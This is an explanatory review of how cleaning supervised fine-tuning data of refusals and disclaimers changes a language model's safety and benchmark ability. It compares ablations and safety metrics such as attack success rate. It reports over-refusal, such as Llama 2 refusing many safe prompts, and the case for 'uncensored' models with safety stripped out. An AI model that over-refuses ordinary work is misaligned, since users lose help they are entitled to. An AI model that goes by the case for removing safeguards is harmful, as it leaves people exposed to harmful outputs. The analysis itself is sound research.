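# How cleaning fine-tuning data changes a language model's safety and refusals

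## How a fine-tuning corpus is cleaned and how safety is measured

Developers first pretrain a large language model to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of writing. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers next use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the base model to imitate example answers to example prompts. Many then add preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The SFT examples form the fine-tuning corpus, which may hold a thousand examples or several million. Before using the corpus, developers usually run scripts that remove stock phrases, duplicates, very short answers and answers with low scores.

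Some of the examples those scripts remove are refusals. Suppose a script deletes every example whose answer contains "I'm sorry, but as an AI language model I cannot", removing thousands in total. The training data then has less boilerplate, but also fewer cases of an assistant turning down a request. A model fine-tuned on it might become more useful, more dangerous, both or neither. Finding out requires experiments, and their results depend on exactly what the script removed and how the experimenters measured safety.

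### Training on a teacher's answers

One training example pairs a prompt, *x*, with an answer, *y*. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the answer is a sequence of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, give a formula for the loss, the quantity that SFT minimises. For a corpus *D* of *K* examples it amounts to

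$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ \sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, assigns to the next token of the example answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The outer sum, divided by *K*, averages over the examples in the corpus. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Training changes θ to reduce the total, which makes the example answers more probable.

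The formula has no term for truth, usefulness or safety, so fine-tuning moves the model towards whatever the corpus contains. Each token in a refusal counts the same as a token in any other answer, so a one-sentence refusal has less weight than a two-page answer.

People no longer write most of the answers in fine-tuning data. Many corpora consist of answers collected from an existing model, the teacher, and include the teacher's refusals. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) points out that models trained on ShareGPT, a large collection of conversations with ChatGPT, inherit some of ChatGPT's guardrails. One of these models, Vicuna, declines to explain how to kill someone, although nobody set out to build a safety dataset for it. The choice of teacher can also determine whether a corpus can be made at all. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*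 (2026) tried to have GPT-4.1 answer ordinary prompts while holding certain unsafe traits, but GPT-4.1 refused, so the paper used a model without such safeguards instead.

### Four routine filters

A keyword filter deletes every example that contains a phrase from a list, usually to stop a new model from copying the teacher model's boilerplate. *Instruction Tuning with Human Curriculum* (2023) describes a typical one, which matched strings such as "As an AI" and removed 1–2% of the samples. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) used keywords to delete all refusals from a public corpus, Tulu2Mix, because some answers began by refusing a harmful request and then fulfilled it, and a model could not learn to refuse coherently from such examples.

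A length filter deletes examples whose prompt or answer falls outside set limits. The upper limit removes examples too long for the training run to handle, and the lower limit removes answers too brief to teach much. Although the method is crude, *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) found that filtering by token length was a stable and efficient way to improve results on very large corpora.

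Deduplication deletes examples that are identical or nearly identical to others, which removes the extra weight that repeated texts get in training. Each copy adds its own term to the loss, so a text that occurs 500 times gets about 500 times the weight of a text that occurs once.

A quality filter is meant to make a corpus smaller and better by keeping only the examples that score highly. The scores may come from another language model or from a formula. One formula tested in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the loss of an answer given its question by the loss of the same answer on its own. The appeal of such filters goes back to earlier work, cited in that paper, in which users preferred models trained on 1,000 carefully chosen examples to models trained on a noisier dataset ten times the size.

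Developers chain these filters together. One pipeline in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* started with 51,991 prompts, after duplicates and prompts of more than 1,200 characters had been dropped. It deleted answers with forbidden keywords, then used GPT-5-mini to rate each remaining answer three times, from 0 to 1, for traces of the trait to be hidden. Only answers with a mean rating of 0 were kept. For two of the traits, in one version of the pipeline, that cutoff removed nearly all the answers, so it was relaxed to 0.15. The cutoff of a model-rated filter can matter more than the idea behind the filter.

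### Three kinds of text that look like refusals

A refusal usually has two parts, which Kim and Kim (2026) separate in *Refuse without Refusal* as the refusal statement and the rationale. When a user asks for research into ways of making counterfeit money, the refusal statement is "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", which would fit any request. The rationale explains what is wrong with this request, and begins "Counterfeiting money is illegal and can result in serious consequences". A keyword filter matches the refusal statement but deletes the whole example, including the rationale.

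Stock refusal sentences also introduce responses that have nothing to do with harm. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) sorts more than 8,600 refusals from public fine-tuning and preference datasets into 16 categories under two headings. "Should not" covers requests that are illegal, invade someone's privacy or seek dangerous information. "Cannot" covers limits of knowledge or access, as when a user asks about an event after the training data ends, requests a picture from a text-only model, or asks about a bug in a program they forgot to paste in. The headings overlap, since a text-only model may decline to draw a graphic image on both grounds.

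A response can include a stock phrase about being an AI and still do what the user asked, as in "As an AI, I have no personal taste, but here are five good novels." Under the coding scheme in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), annotators first label the action as full compliance, partial compliance or non-compliance. They label the main reason and the wording only for non-compliance. The response recommending five novels therefore counts as full compliance.

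Phrase lists do not distinguish safety refusals from admissions of ignorance or harmless disclaimers. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used a list that includes "i cannot", "as an ai" and "i do not have", mostly to set non-answers aside before scoring accuracy. Mixing the three kinds of response is tolerable for that purpose, but a cleaning script that used the same list would delete all three.

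Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, tested whether models internally distinguish questions they cannot answer from questions they should not answer. They built 213 sets of four matched prompts. A set might ask for the phone number of an invented person, which the model cannot know, and of a real private person, which it should not give, with an answerable version of each. For each kind of refusal, they computed the average difference in the model's internal activations between refused and answered prompts. The two differences pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the best-matching layer, where 1 would mean the same direction. A classifier trained to detect safety refusals also detected knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals detected safety refusals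 with only 58–63% accuracy, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The two kinds of refusal therefore overlap but are not interchangeable. Because these measurements were made on finished models, they don't show whether deleting admissions of ignorance from a fine-tuning corpus would weaken safety refusals.

### Four measures of safety

The commonest measure is the attack success rate: the share of harmful test requests that the model fulfils. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it for a harmful behaviour *y* and test prompts *x*₁ to *x*_N as

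$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f_T(x_i),\, y)$$

where *f*_T(*x*ᵢ) is the model's output, cut off after T tokens, and *c* is a classifier that returns 1 if the output exhibits the behaviour and 0 if not. Their benchmark has 510 behaviours, 400 of them in text alone, ranging from cybercrime to harassment. Even T matters. With older measures that search for refusal phrases, changing the length of the output moved the rate by up to 30%, so the benchmark fixes it at 512 tokens.

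The choice of *c* also matters. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compares eight common evaluators on the same 1,040 outputs from two Llama models under one attack. Human labels put the success rate at 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. The evaluators' estimates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two of them disagreed about which model was weaker. Refusal-phrase matching missed few real successes but counted 27 responses as successes that the human annotator had not. This kind of error can seriously mislead studies of data cleaning. If a keyword filter has removed the stock refusal phrases from the corpus, the model may still refuse in other words, and a phrase matcher will record each such refusal as a successful attack.

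Some studies also report the refusal rate on harmful prompts. This rate and the attack success rate don't always add up to 100%, because a garbled answer neither refuses nor fulfils the request, and an answer that declines and then complies does both.

Measuring false refusals requires a separate test. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill weeds in a garden, and 200 unsafe prompts as contrasts. They labelled answers as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal.

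The last measure is toxicity, which concerns hostile language about groups of people. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) built *ToxiGen* to train toxicity detectors. It contains 274,186 machine-written statements about 13 minority groups, half of them toxic and half benign. About 98% of the statements contain no slurs or swearwords, which makes the toxic ones hard to detect. Safety studies such as *WildTeaming at Scale* use *ToxiGen* to test a language model and report the percentage of its outputs that are toxic.

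| Measure | Better when | A model that refuses everything | A model that complies with everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | lower | 0% | near 100% |
| Refusal rate on harmful prompts | higher | 100% | 0% |
| False refusal rate | lower | 100% | 0% |
| Toxicity | lower | 0% | depends on what it writes |

A model that refuses everything thus scores perfectly on attack success rate but is useless. Real models can come close to refusing everything or complying with everything. When Röttger and colleagues tested Llama 2 with its original system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), it fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Mistral's 7B model fully or partly refused almost none of them, but it complied with even the most unsafe requests. Each model would look excellent on one measure alone, attack success rate for Llama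 2 and refusals of safe prompts for Mistral's model.

Refusal rates on harmful prompts and on harmless look-alikes also tend to move together. When Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on ordinary examples mixed with refusals, both rates rose together during training. By the time two of the models were refusing over 90% of harmful prompts, they were also refusing over 20% of the look-alikes. A cleaning step that reduces false refusals may therefore have reduced refusals of every kind, and detecting this requires measuring both rates. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) accordingly plots resistance to attacks against compliance with harmless prompts.

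Single combined scores can be misleading. Besides the separate rates, Kim and Kim report an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) that treats compliance as the positive class. On 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, a model that refuses everything would score 0, but a model that complies with everything would score about 0.71.

### Ablations and random removal

Researchers run an ablation to learn what one part of the corpus does. They train the same base model twice with the same settings, changing only that part of the data. For example, *WildTeaming at Scale* trains Llama 2 7B on Tulu2Mix with and without its refusals. Retraining is the only sure test, because the effect of a deletion is hard to predict. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that filtering out examples of an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly.

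A plain before-and-after comparison still confuses two things, since a filter changes which examples remain and also how many. The remedy is a random-removal control, a third run from which the experimenter deletes the same number of examples at random. Write M for any of the measures above. Then

M(filtered) − M(full) = [M(filtered) − M(random)] + [M(random) − M(full)]

The first bracket is the effect of which examples the filter removes, and the second is the effect of having less data. The second is probably small for a keyword filter that deletes 1–2% of a corpus, but it may not be for a quality filter that deletes half.

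In research on general ability, this control, random selection, has beaten some deliberate selection methods. Ivison and colleagues used several methods to choose 10,000 training examples from a pool of 200,000 and averaged the resulting models' scores over seven tasks. Random selection balanced across data sources scored 42.2, compared with 38.7 for the loss-ratio formula described earlier and 34.2 for choosing the examples with the highest loss. The best method, which looked for examples resembling samples of the target task, beat random selection with a score of 46.4. But *Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) also found that popular strategies often fail to beat random baselines consistently when the datasets and tests change. These results are a reason to be equally suspicious of claims that a filter improves safety.

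The random-deletion control is limited because it also removes refusals, keeping their proportion steady but not their number. For example, if a corpus of 100,000 examples contains 2,000 refusals, a quality filter might delete 50,000 examples, including 1,600 refusals, and leave 400. Deleting 50,000 examples at random would leave about 1,000 refusals, so the two runs would differ by about 600 refusals rather than 1,600. If a few hundred refusals are enough to teach a model to refuse, both runs may look equally safe.

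### Delete, keep or rewrite

Researchers and developers disagree about what to do with refusal-like text. Some delete it because they regard it as noise from the teacher model that makes the new model evasive. Others keep it because they think a model learns from refusals to turn down harmful requests. Others rewrite it, for instance by cutting the stock sentence and keeping the rationale.

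## The case that refusals in the data are noise

People who delete refusals usually argue that the refusals reflect the policy of the teacher model's developer, not a choice by whoever collected the data. The developer trained the teacher to decline certain requests, often in a stock sentence. A new model that imitates these refusals picks up another company's habit and learns nothing about the subject of the question. On this view, refusals are noise, like advertisements left in the middle of a web page.

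The strongest version of the case has three claims. The first is that refusals and disclaimers copied from a teacher model also appear in the fine-tuned model's answers to ordinary questions. The second is that they make the model worse at tasks unrelated to safety. The third is that a developer who wants a safe model should add safety separately at a later stage, instead of keeping whatever refusals the teacher produced. A developer can accept one of these claims without the others, and the evidence for them varies a good deal in quality.

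The view that refusals are mostly a fault has persisted since the early chat models. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open-weight models, describes an internal test of 166 prompts in 32 categories that leading models typically refuse. Models score higher for refusing less, except in three categories, including suicide and self-harm, where they earn credit for refusing. Hermes 4 scored 57.1 in its reasoning mode, compared with 11.34 for GPT-5.

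### Disclaimers in ordinary answers

The best-known case of spillover comes from Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*. They wanted to turn Mistral 7B, a base model, into a chat assistant without paying people to write or rate answers. For SFT, they first trained on all of UltraChat, a corpus of 1.47 million conversations that GPT-3.5-Turbo had generated on 30 topics. The resulting model made capitalisation errors and tended to open its answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was "How do I clean my car?"

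The SFT loss may explain how this happens, though Tunstall and colleagues did not test an explanation. The disclaimer makes sense when a user asks a chatbot about its holidays. Training raises the probability of its opening words after every such prompt, but the model has only the examples from which to learn which prompts call for it. A question about cleaning "my car" looks a lot like one about cleaning "your car", so if the disclaimer is common enough in the corpus, the model may learn to open with it whenever a prompt sounds personal. Because the model predicts each token from the ones before it, the first few words then make the rest of the stock sentence likely.

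Tunstall and colleagues used rules to fix the capitalisation in about 5% of the data, then applied several filters to favour helpful answers and remove the unwanted phrases. The filters removed about 86% of the corpus, leaving about 200,000 conversations.

This is good evidence that spillover occurs, since the researchers ran into it while trying to build something else. But they don't count the stray disclaimers before or after filtering, so it is weak evidence of how much spillover there was. It is also weak evidence of what fixed the problem, because the filters deleted six in seven conversations, including much that wasn't boilerplate. Without a control that removes conversations at random, we can't tell whether the phrases or the size of the dataset mattered.

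The phrase is also a harmless disclaimer, not a refusal, so *Zephyr* supports deleting disclaimers that serve no purpose but has little bearing on whether to delete an answer that declines to help with counterfeiting. Tunstall and colleagues focused on helpfulness and say that their work does not consider safety, such as whether the model produces harmful outputs or gives illegal advice. They therefore did not measure what the deleted conversations had contributed to safety.

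The filtered corpus was still in use two years later, when Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, fine-tuned two small models on the 200,000-conversation version before starting their own experiments. They then found that a preference pair that helps one model can harm another. If the same holds for SFT examples, whether a text is "noise" depends on the model and the purpose, and a corpus filtered for one chat model in 2023 is not clean for every later use.

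Spillover can also be reduced without deleting refusals. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) found in *Tülu 3* that adding contrastive prompts to their SFT data helped stop their models from refusing safe requests. These prompts are meant to show the model both requests it should refuse and similar-looking ones it should answer, so that it relies less on surface resemblance.

### Whether refusals lower ability

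*The Poison of Alignment* (Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment that people most often have in mind when they say refusals make a model less capable. The paper uses "alignment" to mean answers in which the assistant is reluctant to give the information requested. The researchers started with conversations from GoatChat, a chatbot app with over 3 million users. They removed failed exchanges, mixed-language chats and conversations with very short or repetitive messages, merged the rest with a public dataset called Guanaco, and dropped another 17.4% as duplicates. Then they deleted the aligned answers, about a third of the dataset. They reasoned that most of these answers told the user nothing and that many of the prompts were not inappropriate.

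The ablation compared two versions of Meta's base model LLaMA 2 7B, fine-tuned with the same settings, one with the aligned answers and one without. Both versions were tested on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), BBH (hard reasoning tasks), HumanEval (short programming problems) and DROP (reading comprehension that requires some arithmetic).

| Benchmark | LLaMA 2 7B before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned with aligned answers | Fine-tuned without them |
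|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.94 | 45.63 | 49.31 |
| BBH | 32.04 | 34.28 | 35.69 |
| HumanEval | 14.02 | 9.15 | 12.20 |
| DROP | 31.57 | 22.61 | 28.10 |

Removing the aligned answers raised every score by 4% to 33% in relative terms. Bekbayev and colleagues conclude that such answers act like poisoned data, which an attacker plants in a training set to damage a model.

The 33% is the least secure of these figures. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the gain is from 15 solved to 20. Treated as two independent samples, the scores differ by less than one standard error. MMLU is much firmer. It has 15,908 questions, which puts the sampling error of a difference at about 0.6 points, and the gain was 3.7. (Neither calculation allows for the luck of a single training run.)

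A bigger worry is that the two models received different amounts of training. Bekbayev and colleagues went through the data once, in batches of 512, so removing a third of the examples also removed roughly a third of the training steps. They had no control model trained with the same number of examples removed at random. They also mention that training for more than one pass made their models worse. Their learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the model, was five times the peak rate in *Zephyr* at the same batch size. With these settings, less training might well have improved the model, whichever examples they deleted.

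On HumanEval and DROP, both fine-tuned models scored below the LLaMA 2 base model, but deleting the aligned answers recovered about 60% of the loss on each. That is roughly what one would expect if the GoatChat data harmed these skills in general and the smaller dataset simply did less harm. This explanation fits MMLU less well, because the uncleaned model was level with the base model and the cleaned one scored 3.4 points above it. A model that had merely trained less would more likely have stayed close to the base model's score, so the content of the deleted answers probably did matter for MMLU.

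Even on the most favourable reading, the result in *The Poison of Alignment* comes from an unusual corpus, in which one example in three was an answer that the authors considered evasive. The phrase filter in *Instruction Tuning with Human Curriculum* removed only 1–2% of its examples. Training on a large share of non-answers may make a model vague, but it doesn't follow that one in a hundred would do the same. *The Poison of Alignment* also gives no rule for recognising an aligned answer, so it is unclear how many of the deleted answers had refused something dangerous. Some of the most hostile prompts may already have been gone, since the first round of cleaning removed exchanges in which the app had failed to deliver the user's message, possibly because of racist or sexist language.

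According to the paper's abstract, alignment limits harmful content, but the experiment included no safety test. The results therefore show the benefits of removing alignment but not the effect on safety.

### The same question in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

Lambert and colleagues ran a comparable ablation on Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models fine-tuned from Llama 3.1, and measured both safety and general benchmark performance. The SFT corpus has 939,344 prompts, of which 110,983 (about 12%) come from three datasets about safety and declining requests. These datasets cover harmful prompts, adversarial prompts that disguise a harmful request, harmless look-alikes, and questions that a model should not simply answer for other reasons, such as incomplete ones. Lambert and colleagues trained the 8B model with and without these datasets. Their test suite includes the four benchmarks from *The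 Poison of Alignment*, so the changes in the two studies can be compared.

| Benchmark | Change in points after deleting aligned answers from the GoatChat and Guanaco data | Change in points after deleting the safety datasets from the Tülu 3 data |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +3.68 | −0.1 |
| BBH | +1.41 | +0.4 |
| HumanEval | +3.05 | −1.7 |
| DROP | +5.49 | −1.9 |
| Safety average | no test | −18.4 |

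Without the safety data, the model's average over six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7. Most other scores changed little. Grade-school maths rose from 76.2 to 76.9 and competition maths from 31.5 to 32.6, while IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys precise instructions about format, fell from 72.8 to 71.0. Across the eleven non-safety tests, the model trained without safety data was about half a point worse on average. If refusals lowered ability as Bekbayev and colleagues suggest, it should have been better. Lambert and colleagues describe the safety data as "generally orthogonal" to the rest.

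This ablation has no random-removal control either, but another of their runs partly serves as one. They also trained a model without WildChat, a set of 100,000 real conversations with GPT-4, which is nearly as many examples as the safety datasets contain. That model's safety average rose slightly, to 95.2, so the fall to 74.7 came almost entirely from which examples they removed rather than how many.

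The Tülu 3 result is not a perfect rebuttal, because the two teams deleted different things. The Tülu 3 safety datasets were deliberately designed, with chosen prompts, a balance of harmful and harmless requests, and new answers from GPT-4o where the originals came from a weaker model. The aligned answers in GoatChat were simply the ones the app had given its users. A defender of deletion can therefore accept the Tülu 3 result and still argue that accidental refusals do harm, even if carefully made ones don't. Lambert and colleagues partly agree in practice, since they also filtered out answers that contained information about models or their developers, which removes some of the boilerplate that copying brings in.

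The successor project, *Olmo 3* (2025), tested the effect of adding data rather than removing it. The researchers took a base mix of 100,000 examples, added up to 100,000 from one category at a time, and trained a model on each combination. With the mix for ordinary chat models, adding safety data lowered the average over eight benchmarks from 29.0 to 27.0. HumanEval fell from 23.2 to 14.0 and IFEval from 61.7 to 56.0. These drops are weak support for the ability claim, because adding data on precise instruction-following cut HumanEval almost as much, to 14.6, and adding maths cut it to 18.3, though such examples contain almost no refusals. Apparently almost anything that diluted the code in a small mix reduced programming skill somewhat, and safety data caused one of the larger drops.

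With the mix for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, adding safety data raised the average score from 39.2 to 40.9. Most of that gain came from AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, where the score rose from 19.0 to 33.0. The base mix consisted of reasoning problems, so the safety examples may have helped because they were conversational. Neither set of runs includes a safety score, so neither shows how the added data affected safety. The Olmo researchers still kept about 110,000 safety prompts in the SFT data for the final chat model.

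Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) reports a benefit from training on some kinds of refusal. After pretraining, the developers used data from which they had filtered some personal information, unsafe or toxic outputs, duplicates, and examples in which the model misidentifies itself. To reduce made-up answers, they deliberately included data that encourages hedging and refusals, and found that this improved factual accuracy without making other results worse, though the report gives no figures. These refusals are admissions of ignorance, so the finding doesn't show whether safety refusals are also useful, but it does count against phrase filters, which delete both kinds.

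### A large loss of ability in reasoning models

The best modern evidence for the ability claim comes from reasoning models that were later trained to refuse. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that gave harmful answers to 60.4% of their harmful test questions. They fine-tuned it for five passes on 1,000 examples from their own DirectRefusal dataset, which pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a flat refusal. The share of harmful answers fell to 0.8%, but average accuracy on three hard science and mathematics tests fell from 63.40 to 32.49, below the 40.76 scored by the model s1.1-32B was built from. Two other reasoning models each lost about 15 points on the science test after the same training.

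No result in the GoatChat experiment is this stark. But the damage may have come from the style of reasoning in DirectRefusal rather than from its refusals. Every example that teaches the model to decline a harmful request also shows it thinking briefly and in the same words, and a model that copies that habit on an olympiad problem will do badly. Huang and colleagues' second dataset supports this explanation. It also contains answers to harmful questions, but with long chains of reasoning, and training on it left average accuracy at 56.31. However, it was much less effective at making the model safe, with 30.8% of answers still harmful.

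Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, followed this up on the smaller s1.1-7B. Ordinary training on DirectRefusal cut its average accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%, and its score on a set of 500 maths problems from 81.4% to 10.2%. They then had the model restate each piece of reasoning and each refusal in its own words, threw out restatements that rambled or commented on the task, and trained on the rest. With this training, average accuracy was 48.7% and the share of safe responses was 96.3%, compared with 99.5% safe responses with the original wording and 38.3% before any safety training.

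About three-quarters of the lost accuracy came back while the model still refused nearly everything it should. Much of the harm must therefore have come from how unfamiliar the examples were to the model, in wording or in length of reasoning, rather than from refusing itself. The experiment doesn't show which of the two mattered more, since a model that restates stock reasoning in its own words may also make it longer. A nine-point loss remained, which still matters. But the finding weakens the ability claim as an argument for deleting refusals, because it implies that a developer can keep the refusal and change the text. It also helps explain why copied refusals might do more harm than purpose-made ones, since copied refusals are by definition in another model's words.

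### Safety as a separate addition

The remaining claim is that alignment can come later. QuixiAI's *WizardLM-13B-Uncensored* is a version of the WizardLM chat model trained on a dataset from which responses containing "alignment / moralizing" had been removed. According to its model card, the page that accompanies the download, the purpose was to produce a model without built-in alignment, so that alignment of any sort "can be added separately".

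A serious engineering argument for removing refusals is that those copied from a teacher model reflect one company's policy at one time, and are scattered through the data where they are hard to find or revise. A medical service, a crime novelist's writing tool and a tutor for children need different limits, and none of them needs exactly ChatGPT's. If the safety behaviour is in a separate component, its developer can choose, test and replace it without rebuilding the assistant. A neutral starting model would then suit everyone, including those who want stricter limits than the teacher had.

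The Tülu 3 ablation lends this argument some support, even though it undermines the claim about ability. If removing the safety data leaves other skills about where they were, then safety is fairly separable, and a developer can change one without much disturbing the other. But Lambert and colleagues only kept the safety data as a separate dataset, which they mixed into the same SFT run as everything else. The model card proposes a separate training stage after the assistant has learned to be helpful, which is a stronger proposal and needs its own evidence.

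The card reports no measurement of safety before or after. A later safety stage can also reduce accuracy, as it did in Huang and colleagues' results. Adding safety later is still possible. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), on a small Brazilian Portuguese model, describes a dedicated round of safety training after general SFT, though it took three attempts to balance safety against helpfulness, and the mix had to include harmless requests and general data as well as refusals. The larger open projects train for safety earlier, during SFT. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured the chat version of Olmo 3 at each stage and found unsafe answers on one benchmark in 39.0% of cases for the base model, 3.0% after SFT and 3.9% at the end. The 8B Tülu 3 model scored 93.1 on safety after SFT, 87.2 after preference training and 85.5 in its final form, even though the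 preference data included safety prompts. Neither project tried leaving safety out of SFT and adding it afterwards, so these figures describe common practice and don't prove that the other order fails.

Adding safety separately also has a practical problem, which is that somebody has to do it. The WizardLM card warns that an uncensored model has no guardrails and that users are responsible for what they do with it, but anyone who downloads the model can use it without adding any. *Zephyr* did have a later stage of preference training, on answers that GPT-4 had rated for qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and following instructions, but its developers had left safety for future work.

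## The case that refusal examples teach safety

The arguments for keeping and for deleting refusals both start from the fact that SFT makes a model imitate its examples. A corpus that shows an assistant turning down a request for bomb-making instructions makes the model more likely to turn down such requests. If a filter removes all of those examples, the remaining data shows an assistant that does whatever users ask. This argument applies even when the refusals reflect another company's policy or got into the corpus by accident.

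To test the argument, researchers have to delete the refusals from a corpus, retrain the model and measure its safety. Bekbayev and colleagues did not do this with GoatChat. *WildTeaming at Scale* reports the most direct test, because the project required a corpus without refusals as the starting point for a new safety dataset.

### Deleting the refusals from Tulu2Mix

Tulu2Mix is a general-purpose fine-tuning corpus that combines human-written answers with answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4. Its ShareGPT conversations include some of ChatGPT's refusals. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023) introduced the corpus with 326,154 examples. The WildTeaming researchers deleted answers containing phrases such as "I apologize, but" and "As an AI language model, I don't have personal", which left about 300,000 examples. Their filter therefore removed roughly 26,000, or 8%. The second phrase usually opens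 a harmless disclaimer, so some of the deleted answers were not refusals of dangerous requests.

They then fine-tuned the base model Llama 2 7B on each version of the corpus, going through the data twice with the same settings.

| Measure | Full Tulu2Mix | Refusals deleted |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench attack success rate (lower is better) | 20.8% | 59.1% |
| ToxiGen toxicity (lower is better) | 3.3% | 65.9% |
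| Refusals of harmful XSTest prompts (higher is better) | 83.0% | 79.5% |
| False refusals on XSTest (lower is better) | 9.6% | 8.4% |
| AlpacaEval, share of answers preferred to an older model's (higher is better) | 72.7% | 75.9% |
| MT-Bench, conversation quality from 1 to 10 (higher is better) | 5.87 | 5.84 |

On 159 direct requests for something harmful from HarmBench, the model trained on the full corpus fulfilled 33, and the model trained without refusals fulfilled 94. The model trained without refusals was also less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts written to disguise a harmful request or persuade the model to break its rules). On one set of human-written jailbreaks, the attack success rate rose from 49.7% to 66.0%.

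The benefits of deletion were small by comparison. False refusals, which deletion might have been expected to fix, fell only from 24 to 21 out of 250. The gain on AlpacaEval was about one and a half standard errors if its 805 prompts count as independent samples. Some ability scores improved, with BBH rising from 42.4 to 45.0 and a multilingual reading test from 44.7 to 47.7, while MMLU was flat. These gains mildly support the view that refusals and disclaimers are noise, but they came with nearly three times as many harmful answers.

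The experiment has no random-removal control, so the damage could have come from having 26,000 fewer examples. Another run makes this unlikely. The researchers also trained on a random half of the filtered corpus, which removed about 150,000 more examples. Attack success on the 159 direct requests rose by a further 10 points, to 69.2%, but it hardly changed over all 320 HarmBench test prompts (54.4% to 55.3%), and toxicity rose only from 65.9% to 67.8%. These changes are much smaller than the rises of 38 points in attack success and 63 in toxicity that followed the removal of the 26,000 examples, so having fewer examples probably doesn't explain those rises. The comparison is weaker than a proper control because it starts from a corpus that had already lost its refusals, and each figure comes from a single training run.

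The researchers filtered the corpus because they thought a model could not learn to refuse coherently from answers that decline and then comply. Their baseline suggests that a model can learn quite a lot from such answers, since the flawed refusals, along with any sound ones in the corpus, kept it from fulfilling most of HarmBench's direct requests.

### Why some scores collapsed and others barely moved

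This filter seems nearly harmless when judged by XSTest alone, but seems to have destroyed the model's safety when judged by ToxiGen alone. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the tests work, although the paper doesn't investigate this.

For ToxiGen, the researchers took 500 toxic statements about each of 13 minority groups and asked the model to continue them. A model that does as the prompt asks will write more of the same, so the score depends almost entirely on whether the model declines or changes the tone. Because all 6,500 prompts have much the same form, losing that one habit changes thousands of results at once. Earlier results fit this explanation. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), which introduced an earlier version of the mix, a model fine-tuned on human-written datasets wrote toxic continuations 76.9% of the time, compared with 0.1% when GPT-written answers were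 added to the training data.

HarmBench scores also depend on whether the model declines, but the requests are more varied. Removing refusals from the training data raised compliance with harassment requests from zero to 71%, and with requests about chemical and biological weapons or drugs from 7% to 55%. Compliance with misinformation requests rose less, from 54% to 69%, because it was already high in the model trained on the full corpus.

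XSTest is scored more generously than HarmBench. Its GPT-4 judge counted an answer as a refusal if it warned, even implicitly, that the request was improper, whereas HarmBench's classifier checks whether the answer does the harmful thing. A model that gives a warning and then the instructions can therefore pass XSTest but fail HarmBench. Deleting refusals from the fine-tuning data may have turned many of the model's firm refusals into answers of this kind.

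The form of the request may matter too. XSTest prompts are mostly questions, while many HarmBench prompts are instructions. Bianchi and colleagues found that a LLaMA model trained without safety data gave safe answers when asked for its opinion of a hateful claim, but unsafe ones when told to argue for the same claim. A model may learn from pretraining how people usually respond to an offensive question, but not that an assistant should sometimes refuse an instruction.

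The XSTest change is 7 fewer refusals out of 200. This is less than one standard error, so it is too small to interpret. The HarmBench change is more than seven standard errors.

### Replacing the deleted refusals

The WildTeaming researchers deleted the refusals to replace them with better ones. Their dataset, WildJailbreak, has four kinds of example: direct harmful requests, jailbreaks that disguise harmful requests, and harmless requests resembling each. GPT-4 wrote the direct requests and GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, which decline the harmful requests with an explanation and fulfil the harmless ones. They added 50,000 examples of each kind to the filtered corpus. For comparison, they tried three older public sources of safety data, separately and together: the preference datasets HH-RLHF and Safe-RLHF, and DAN, a collection of jailbreaks.

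| Added to the filtered corpus | HarmBench attack success | ToxiGen toxicity | Harmful XSTest prompts refused | False refusals on XSTest | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.1% | 65.9% | 79.5% | 8.4% | 75.9% |
| DAN | 53.5% | 57.9% | 81.0% | 7.6% | 72.4% |
| HH-RLHF | 45.3% | 41.5% | 92.0% | 14.0% | 68.4% |
| Safe-RLHF | 77.4% | 70.3% | 72.0% | 6.4% | 72.0% |
| All three older sources | 66.0% | 56.8% | 72.0% | 7.6% | 70.4% |
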